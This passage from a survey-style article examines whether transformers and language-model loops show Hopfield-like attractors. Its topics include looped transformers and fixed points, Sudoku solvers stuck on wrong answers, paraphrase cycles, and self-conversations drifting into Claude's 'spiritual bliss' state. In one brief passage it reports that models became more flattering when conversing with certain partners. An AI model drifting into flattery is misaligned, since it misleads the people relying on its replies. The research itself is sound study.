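| Difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
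| Random direction | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models and at several layers. Gradually rotating these directions toward random ones lowered the exponent to 2.

The effect is small. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture needs a disturbance only about 5% larger than either direction alone, compared with a largest possible difference of 41%. However, the chosen directions probably match the model's real features only roughly, which may lower the exponent. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones.

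The sum in the formula has the same form as the energy of a dense associative memory, where a power above 2 also favors single patterns over mixtures. But in the transformer, the sum describes how strongly later layers react to a disturbance, and the experiment does not show that the layers lower any such quantity. The successful prediction came from the theory of superposition rather than attractor theory.

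### Why a plateau is not yet a basin

In a Hopfield interpretation, a small disturbance leaves the state inside its basin, later layers remove the error, and the jump occurs where the state crosses into another basin. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. This supports the interpretation, because it is what one would expect if each layer removed part of the error.

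But a sharp jump can occur without repeated correction. For example, a single attention head might have two keys of equal length a distance d apart, and a query that moves in a straight line from the first key to the second. If βd² = 20, the second key receives 0.7% of the weight when the query is a quarter of the way there, 50% at the midpoint and 99.3% at three quarters. One pass therefore produces two plateaus with a jump between them, and many ordinary classifiers behave the same way.

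The altered state also has no fixed point to return to, because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. The experiments compare the altered run with an undisturbed one, so they can show at most that the two runs come closer together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention broad basins as one possible explanation of plateaus. Another is that the layers push unusual activations back toward the normal range, without favoring any particular feature.

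### Tokens that attract one another

A separate mathematical theory describes how the tokens in a text move relative to each other. In *A mathematical perspective on transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues studied a simplified transformer that has only attention, uses the same weights in every layer and keeps all token vectors at length 1. In the simplest version, the token vectors themselves serve as the queries, keys and values. Each token moves toward an average of all the tokens, weighted by similarity, so tokens attract one another.

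For two tokens at an angle θ, the angle changes at the rate

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))),

where one unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer. At β = 10, two tokens 30° apart come within 3° of each other in about three units of time. Two tokens at right angles need more than 1,000.

With many tokens, nearby ones therefore gather into clusters that persist for a long time before merging. Under broad conditions, all the tokens eventually meet at a single point. Geshkovski and colleagues later proved in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) that partial clusters can last for a time that grows exponentially with β. These clusters are temporary, unlike Ramsauer and colleagues' metastable states, but a real transformer could run out of layers long before the clusters merge.

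The prompt determines where the clusters form, so they are not stored patterns like the attractors in a Hopfield network, whose locations depend on the network's connections. In this simple version, rotating all the starting vectors together rotates the clusters too, so the weights do not favor any location. Learned weights can favor particular directions, but a cluster by itself shows only that tokens in one text have become similar.

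### Looped transformers and their fixed points

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before outputting a token, so it can have true fixed points. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models on 256 school mathematics problems and compared the state after each pass with the state after 128 passes. Three models (Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama) quickly approached a fixed point, while Ouro kept drifting. The researchers report that the vast majority of tokens converge. Each layer in the block has its own fixed point, so a settled model repeats the same cycle of activations on every pass.

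The three models that settled feed the input back into the block on every pass, and Ouro does not. In tests with untrained networks, none of the designs was stable without this repeated input. Blayney and colleagues also trained small models in which they could set how much of the old state carried over to the next pass. With a factor of 0.25, predictions remained stable well beyond the 16 passes used in training, but they got worse with a factor of 1.

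*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) shows that tokens in Huginn approach fixed points after different numbers of passes, and that later tokens sometimes do so before earlier ones.

The input enters on every pass, so each prompt defines its own update rule and its own fixed points. These fixed points are more like solutions to an equation set by the prompt than patterns stored in the weights. Convergence from one starting state also does not show whether the prompt has other fixed points.

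In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) built Attractor Models on the finding that most tokens converge. A large transformer proposes an output vector for each position, and a smaller module refines it until it stops changing. A solver reaches this fixed point faster than plain repetition. At up to 770 million parameters, these models predicted text better than ordinary transformers and Parcae models of the same size, with 25–31% less training computation than Parcae. In a smaller version, 99.7% of tokens converged when the module received the proposal at every step, compared with 12.4% when it received the proposal only at the start.

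During training, the proposals moved so close to the fixed points that the finished model needed only one refinement step, or even none. The search for a fixed point therefore shaped what the model learned. Despite the models' name, a fixed point they find is not necessarily an attractor, because a solver can find one that repeated updates would move away from.

### Convergence to wrong answers

The closest counterparts to spurious states appear in small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped transformer with 27 million parameters, solves 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked its internal state on individual puzzles. In some failures the state kept changing, and in others it settled on a wrong solution.

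For one puzzle, Ren and Liu found a correct and an incorrect attractor. From starting states closer to the correct one, the model reached the solution in one or two updates. From states closer to the incorrect one, it stayed stuck for many updates or permanently. They also counted repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. The incorrect attractor was at a shallow minimum of this count, which rose slightly on the way to the solution. Ren and Liu consider it premature to say that the model minimizes the count.

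Most failures do not seem to be of this kind. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) followed the same model on 200 Sudokus. The state settled into a compact cluster in the 93 it solved, but in the 107 failures the states as a group remained dispersed and kept oscillating. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,320 Sudokus that a related network, the Tiny Recursive Model, had failed to solve even with many extra updates. Only 239 runs (5.5%) had come to rest near a fixed point, while 4,073 were still moving irregularly.

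Shi and colleagues then disturbed each of the 239 resting states 16 times at several strengths and let the network run for 64 more updates:

| Size of disturbance, relative to the state | Same wrong answer at the end | Return to the original state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 43.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 16.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 6.8% |

The wrong answers were extremely stable, even when the network did not return to its original state after a disturbance. This may be because many internal states produce the same answer, or because the return is slow. A small disturbance typically shrank to an estimated 92% of its size at each update, which would leave about 0.5% after 64 updates, and that could still be too much to pass the strict test for return. In the failures where the state kept moving irregularly, it also tended to stay in the same region after a disturbance, so some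 of these failures may be attractors made up of many states.

These experiments have a repeated update rule, wrong resting states and a test of what happens after a disturbance, as in a Hopfield network. But the Sudoku version of the Tiny Recursive Model, unlike the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, uses no attention. The comparison with stored patterns is also imperfect because the correct solution to a new puzzle was not in the training data, so neither the right nor the wrong attractors were stored. Only the rules of Sudoku distinguish them, and Hopfield theory does not predict how many wrong attractors there will be or what they will look like.

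Random noise did not free the network from these states, but changing the puzzle's description could. Shi and colleagues added tentative digits to the input, or rewrote the puzzle in an equivalent form, then restarted the network. This raised accuracy to 99.7%, compared with 98.1% from running the same network longer. In one example, adding a tentative digit made a wrong state that had stopped changing move by 22.5% of its length in one update. For smaller networks that solve four-by-four Sudokus, computer-assisted proofs show that changing the input can make a wrong attractor merge with an unstable fixed point and disappear. In the original Hopfield network, the input sets only the starting state, but here it also changes which attractors exist.

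### A test of "concept attractors"

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) propose that ordinary, unlooped language models also have attractors, one or more for each concept. They found that prompts about the same subject often produce similar activations at a particular layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, questions about *The Lord of the Rings* formed a cluster at layer 24, separate from questions about *Harry Potter*. They estimated a concept's attractor by averaging the activations of its prompts at that layer.

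They also fitted a simple repeated map to the change between the first activations and the later cluster, but they required the map to be contractive, meaning it always brings states closer together. Repeating any such map leads to a single fixed point, so the fitted map's fixed point is not evidence that the model has one.

The averages are still useful. Subtracting the average for toxic text during generation lowered a toxicity score for Llama-2-7B from 71.6 to 37.7, although the output shared less wording with the reference text. In another test, the researchers blocked answers whose activations resembled the average for an author the model was supposed to forget. On the hardest version of the test, this caught more than 90% of the relevant questions with little loss of general ability. Adding the average for a programming language made the model translate code into that language.

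These interventions show that the averages contain information about a concept and can influence the output, but none tests for a basin by disturbing a state near the average. Chytas and Singh even suggest that models describing an image drift from a "visual attractor" toward a text-only one, and they reduced false descriptions by adding the visual vector again at every generation step.

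## Conversations and paraphrases that settle into a pattern

A program can feed a language model's output back to it as input indefinitely, and the loop often settles into behavior that nobody designed.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had language models paraphrase 1,000 English and 400 Chinese sentences, then repeatedly paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds in total. Although a sentence has many valid paraphrases, each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. When paraphrasing a sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini wrote "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

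To measure this, the researchers used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance. If the text repeats exactly every two rounds, τ is 1. In English, Llama 3 70B had the lowest score, 0.60, and GPT-4o scored 0.81. A single paraphrase typically differed from its source by 0.68, so texts two rounds apart would score only 0.32 if they were no more alike than that. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the evidence for a cycle is that versions one round apart differed more than versions two rounds apart.

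The researchers then tried to break the cycle, using longer paragraphs. It survived when they picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they alternated among four models. More randomness in the choice of tokens did not break it either, until the output became nonsense. Other changes weakened it:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
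| Synonyms for 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions in 5% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycles arise partly because paraphrasing is reversible. The model has to change the text, and the previous version is a likely wording that differs from the current one. If this is right, other reversible tasks should also produce cycles, and they did, with scores of 0.65 to 0.87 for tasks such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth. When the model also saw the previous version and had to avoid it, the cycle lengthened to three rounds. These results do test the explanation, but it concerns the task and does not involve stored patterns.

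Reversibility alone would not create an attractor, because if a model undid every paraphrase exactly, every text would belong to a two-step cycle and none would attract its neighbors. The models' uncertainty about each new paraphrase fell over the rounds, which suggests that they converged on a few favored wordings. However, the experiments with edited text measured only whether the models kept alternating between two wordings, which could have differed from the original two.

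Whether a loop settles can depend on the prompt. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), one prompt made the loop converge on a small region of meaning, while another made it keep drifting without forming lasting clusters. The weights alone therefore do not determine whether there is an attractor.

### Two copies of Claude

In a conversation, the state is the whole transcript, which grows with every turn and never repeats exactly, so only the kind of message can settle into a pattern. The best-known example comes from the system card, or test report, that Anthropic released in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task.

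In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By turn 30, most conversations were about cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training for it.

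The same state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those interactions reached it within 50 turns, so quite different starting points could lead to it. But when the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. The conversations in the experiment therefore reached the final stage partly because the copies could not end them.

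### Where different models end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for end states in debates. Two copies of a model discussed one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one copy supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The researchers converted every message to a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that differences in subject would not hide differences between models. The conversations began in a shared region of this space, and then each model's conversations moved toward their own region.

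To measure how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping took each model's final messages and found the other model whose final messages were closest. Their separation score divides the average squared distance between the two sets by the average squared distance of the first model's messages from their own center. Across eight models, the score ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (One of the eight, Claude Opus 4.5, ran for only 10 turns.)

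Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as a sign of distinct regions. But the distance between two sets of points already includes the spread of both. If W_A and W_B are the spreads and D is the distance between the centers, the score equals

1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A.

The score is therefore always above 1, and two models with identical sets of final messages would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The score cannot establish a consistent difference between models, though a low score does not rule one out.

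Two controls provide better evidence that the region where a model's conversations end is reproducible and does not come from the debate roles alone. When both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", the conversations still moved to regions that depended on the model. The runs also ended in similar places when the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds.

Ko and Geiping then paired different models. They measured how far each model moved toward its partner's usual endpoint, on a scale where 0 means it ended where it does with a copy of itself and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least on average, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the most, at 0.67. In the most one-sided pair, Nemotron moved 0.54 further toward Claude Haiku than Claude Haiku moved toward Nemotron. Over 17 pairs, the two models ended 24% closer together on average than they did when each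 talked to itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended no closer.

The size of the pull is hard to interpret because an apparent pull can also arise by chance. Random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are all about equally far apart. If a model's usual endpoint, its partner's usual endpoint and the new endpoint were three such points, the pull would be about 0.5, and the sideways movement, away from the line between the two usual endpoints, would be about 0.87 times the length of that line. The measured sideways movements averaged 0.73 to 0.89. A suitable baseline would be the apparent pull in a second conversation between two copies of the same model, where no different model is present to exert a pull.

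Changes in style are clearer evidence of influence. A separate language model rated every message for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies of Claude Haiku talking to each other commented on the conversation itself by far the most (0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5), and other models did this more when talking to Claude Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves. Models also became more flattering when they talked to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. These blended styles are not mixture states in the Hopfield sense, because a new partner changes the update rule.

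### Which models reach the spiritual state

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether the spiritual state occurs only in Claude. They had each of seven models hold five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, using a prompt that offered complete freedom to explore any topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each transcript to one of six stages, from greetings to symbolic fragments. The researchers counted the last two stages as spiritual bliss.

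Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached those stages within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier stages. Models from different developers can therefore settle into this state, and models from the same developer can differ in whether they do.

The opening also matters. When DeepSeek V4 Flash started with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!", none of its three conversations reached the spiritual state. The two conversations in which the prompt described it as a tax accountant, honest in one and helping clients evade taxes in the other, didn't reach it either.

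Lopez-Sola and colleagues plotted how quickly the stage was changing against the stage. For the four models, the rate of change approached zero at the last two stages. The researchers compare this to a stable node, a fixed point that nearby states approach without circling. But the scale ends at stage six, so a conversation at the top can only stay there or fall back. The scale also measures progress toward only one end state. In one Grok conversation, rated at stage one, message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket" and followed the next step of a lawsuit. That conversation also seems to have settled into a pattern, but one the scale does not cover.

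Anthropic reached a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it compared several Claude models, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each:

| Model | Type of ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
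| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Anthropic found no spiritual bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward, which includes Sonnet 4.5. Its disagreement with Lopez-Sola and colleagues may be due to their different definitions. Anthropic looked for long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quiet, meditative endings. The two groups also used different prompts. A claim that a model has this attractor therefore depends on how the researcher defines it.

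### Possible causes

One explanation is that small biases accumulate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander compares the conversations to chains in which an image model repeatedly redraws its own output and ends with a caricature. If each copy of Claude is slightly warmer or more philosophical than the message it answers, 30 turns can turn a mild tendency into an extreme one. The gradual stages fit this account, as does the absence of the spiritual stage when conversations end early. But in Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, each model's stated opinion settled at a particular level instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Accumulation also does not explain why a conversation stops changing where it does.

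A second explanation is that training reinforces a particular character, and the model returns to it when no human directs the conversation. This would explain why end states vary between models and between generations of Claude. The most direct evidence comes from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a February 2026 post from the MATS research program, which tested saved versions of the open model OLMo from different points in its training. Late in the first stage, which trains on example answers, every conversation became a word-for-word loop of stock assistant phrases. The next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, produced more varied conversations. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations ended in short meditative messages.

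Training thus changes the end state, but these tests used only five conversations per version and did not identify which training examples were responsible. The finished OLMo models had no single characteristic ending. Models from four companies reached a similar spiritual state, which would be surprising if the character of the ending came only from each company's own training, although the models may share training data.

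A simpler explanation for the repetition itself is that language models tend to repeat text already in their context, and each repetition makes another more likely. Wang and colleagues cite this self-reinforcement as a cause of the paraphrase cycles. It could account for endless goodbyes and single emoji, whatever the subject, but not for why the conversations turn to consciousness rather than lawsuits. The explanations are compatible, since training could create the initial tendency, accumulation could strengthen it, and repetition could keep the conversation from moving on.

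### What would make "attractor" more than a description

These loops settle, at least in the sense that similar endings recur from different starts, but they fail the other two tests. Nobody has a list of the patterns that the models store, so nobody can say whether a spiritual conversation is a memory of training text, a generalization from it or a spurious state. No known energy function governs the loop, and researchers named these end states after seeing them, without having predicted any of them from a model's weights.

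Recurrence also does not show whether the end states have basins. The MATS post describes a trial with GPT-5.2, whose conversations with itself tend to turn into designing procedures and frameworks. Explicitly forbidding this in the prompt delayed it, but by turn 22 the copies were building a decision system again. This suggests a basin, but the prompt was present throughout, so it changed how every turn was generated. To test for a basin, one has to let the conversation settle, disturb it once and see whether it returns to the same pattern.

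Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted passages of different lengths partway through. Software grouped the texts by meaning into clusters, which served as approximate basins of attraction. Even without an insertion, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so a change of cluster is weak evidence that an insertion had any effect.

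The more useful measure is how often the insertion pushed a run out of its cluster and the run was still outside at the end. With 400-token insertions, this happened in about 36% of runs when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters and about 50% when it kept everything. With 1,500-token insertions and everything kept, it happened in 75–80%. Much of the apparent recovery in the 12,000-character version may have come from the program deleting the inserted text, not from the model correcting for it.

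The same experiment would work for the spiritual state. A researcher could wait until a conversation reached it, insert a message on another topic, such as a broken spreadsheet, and compare the later turns with those of undisturbed copies. If conversations returned after short interruptions but not after long ones, and the threshold was similar across many runs, the researcher would have measured the state's basin.

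*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) shows how much more the theory can predict when the state of the loop varies continuously. The study located a boundary between two basins and, on it, a saddle, a state that attracts the loop from some directions and repels it in others. It used the rate at which the saddle repels nearby states to predict that a loop started ten times closer to the boundary should take about 59 more steps to leave the saddle. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, whereas "Claude has a bliss attractor" fits almost any conversation that ends in a similar mood. However, the prediction comes from the general theory of dynamical systems. Applying associative memory theory would require using what a model has stored to predict which end states it has, or how large a disturbance each can survive.
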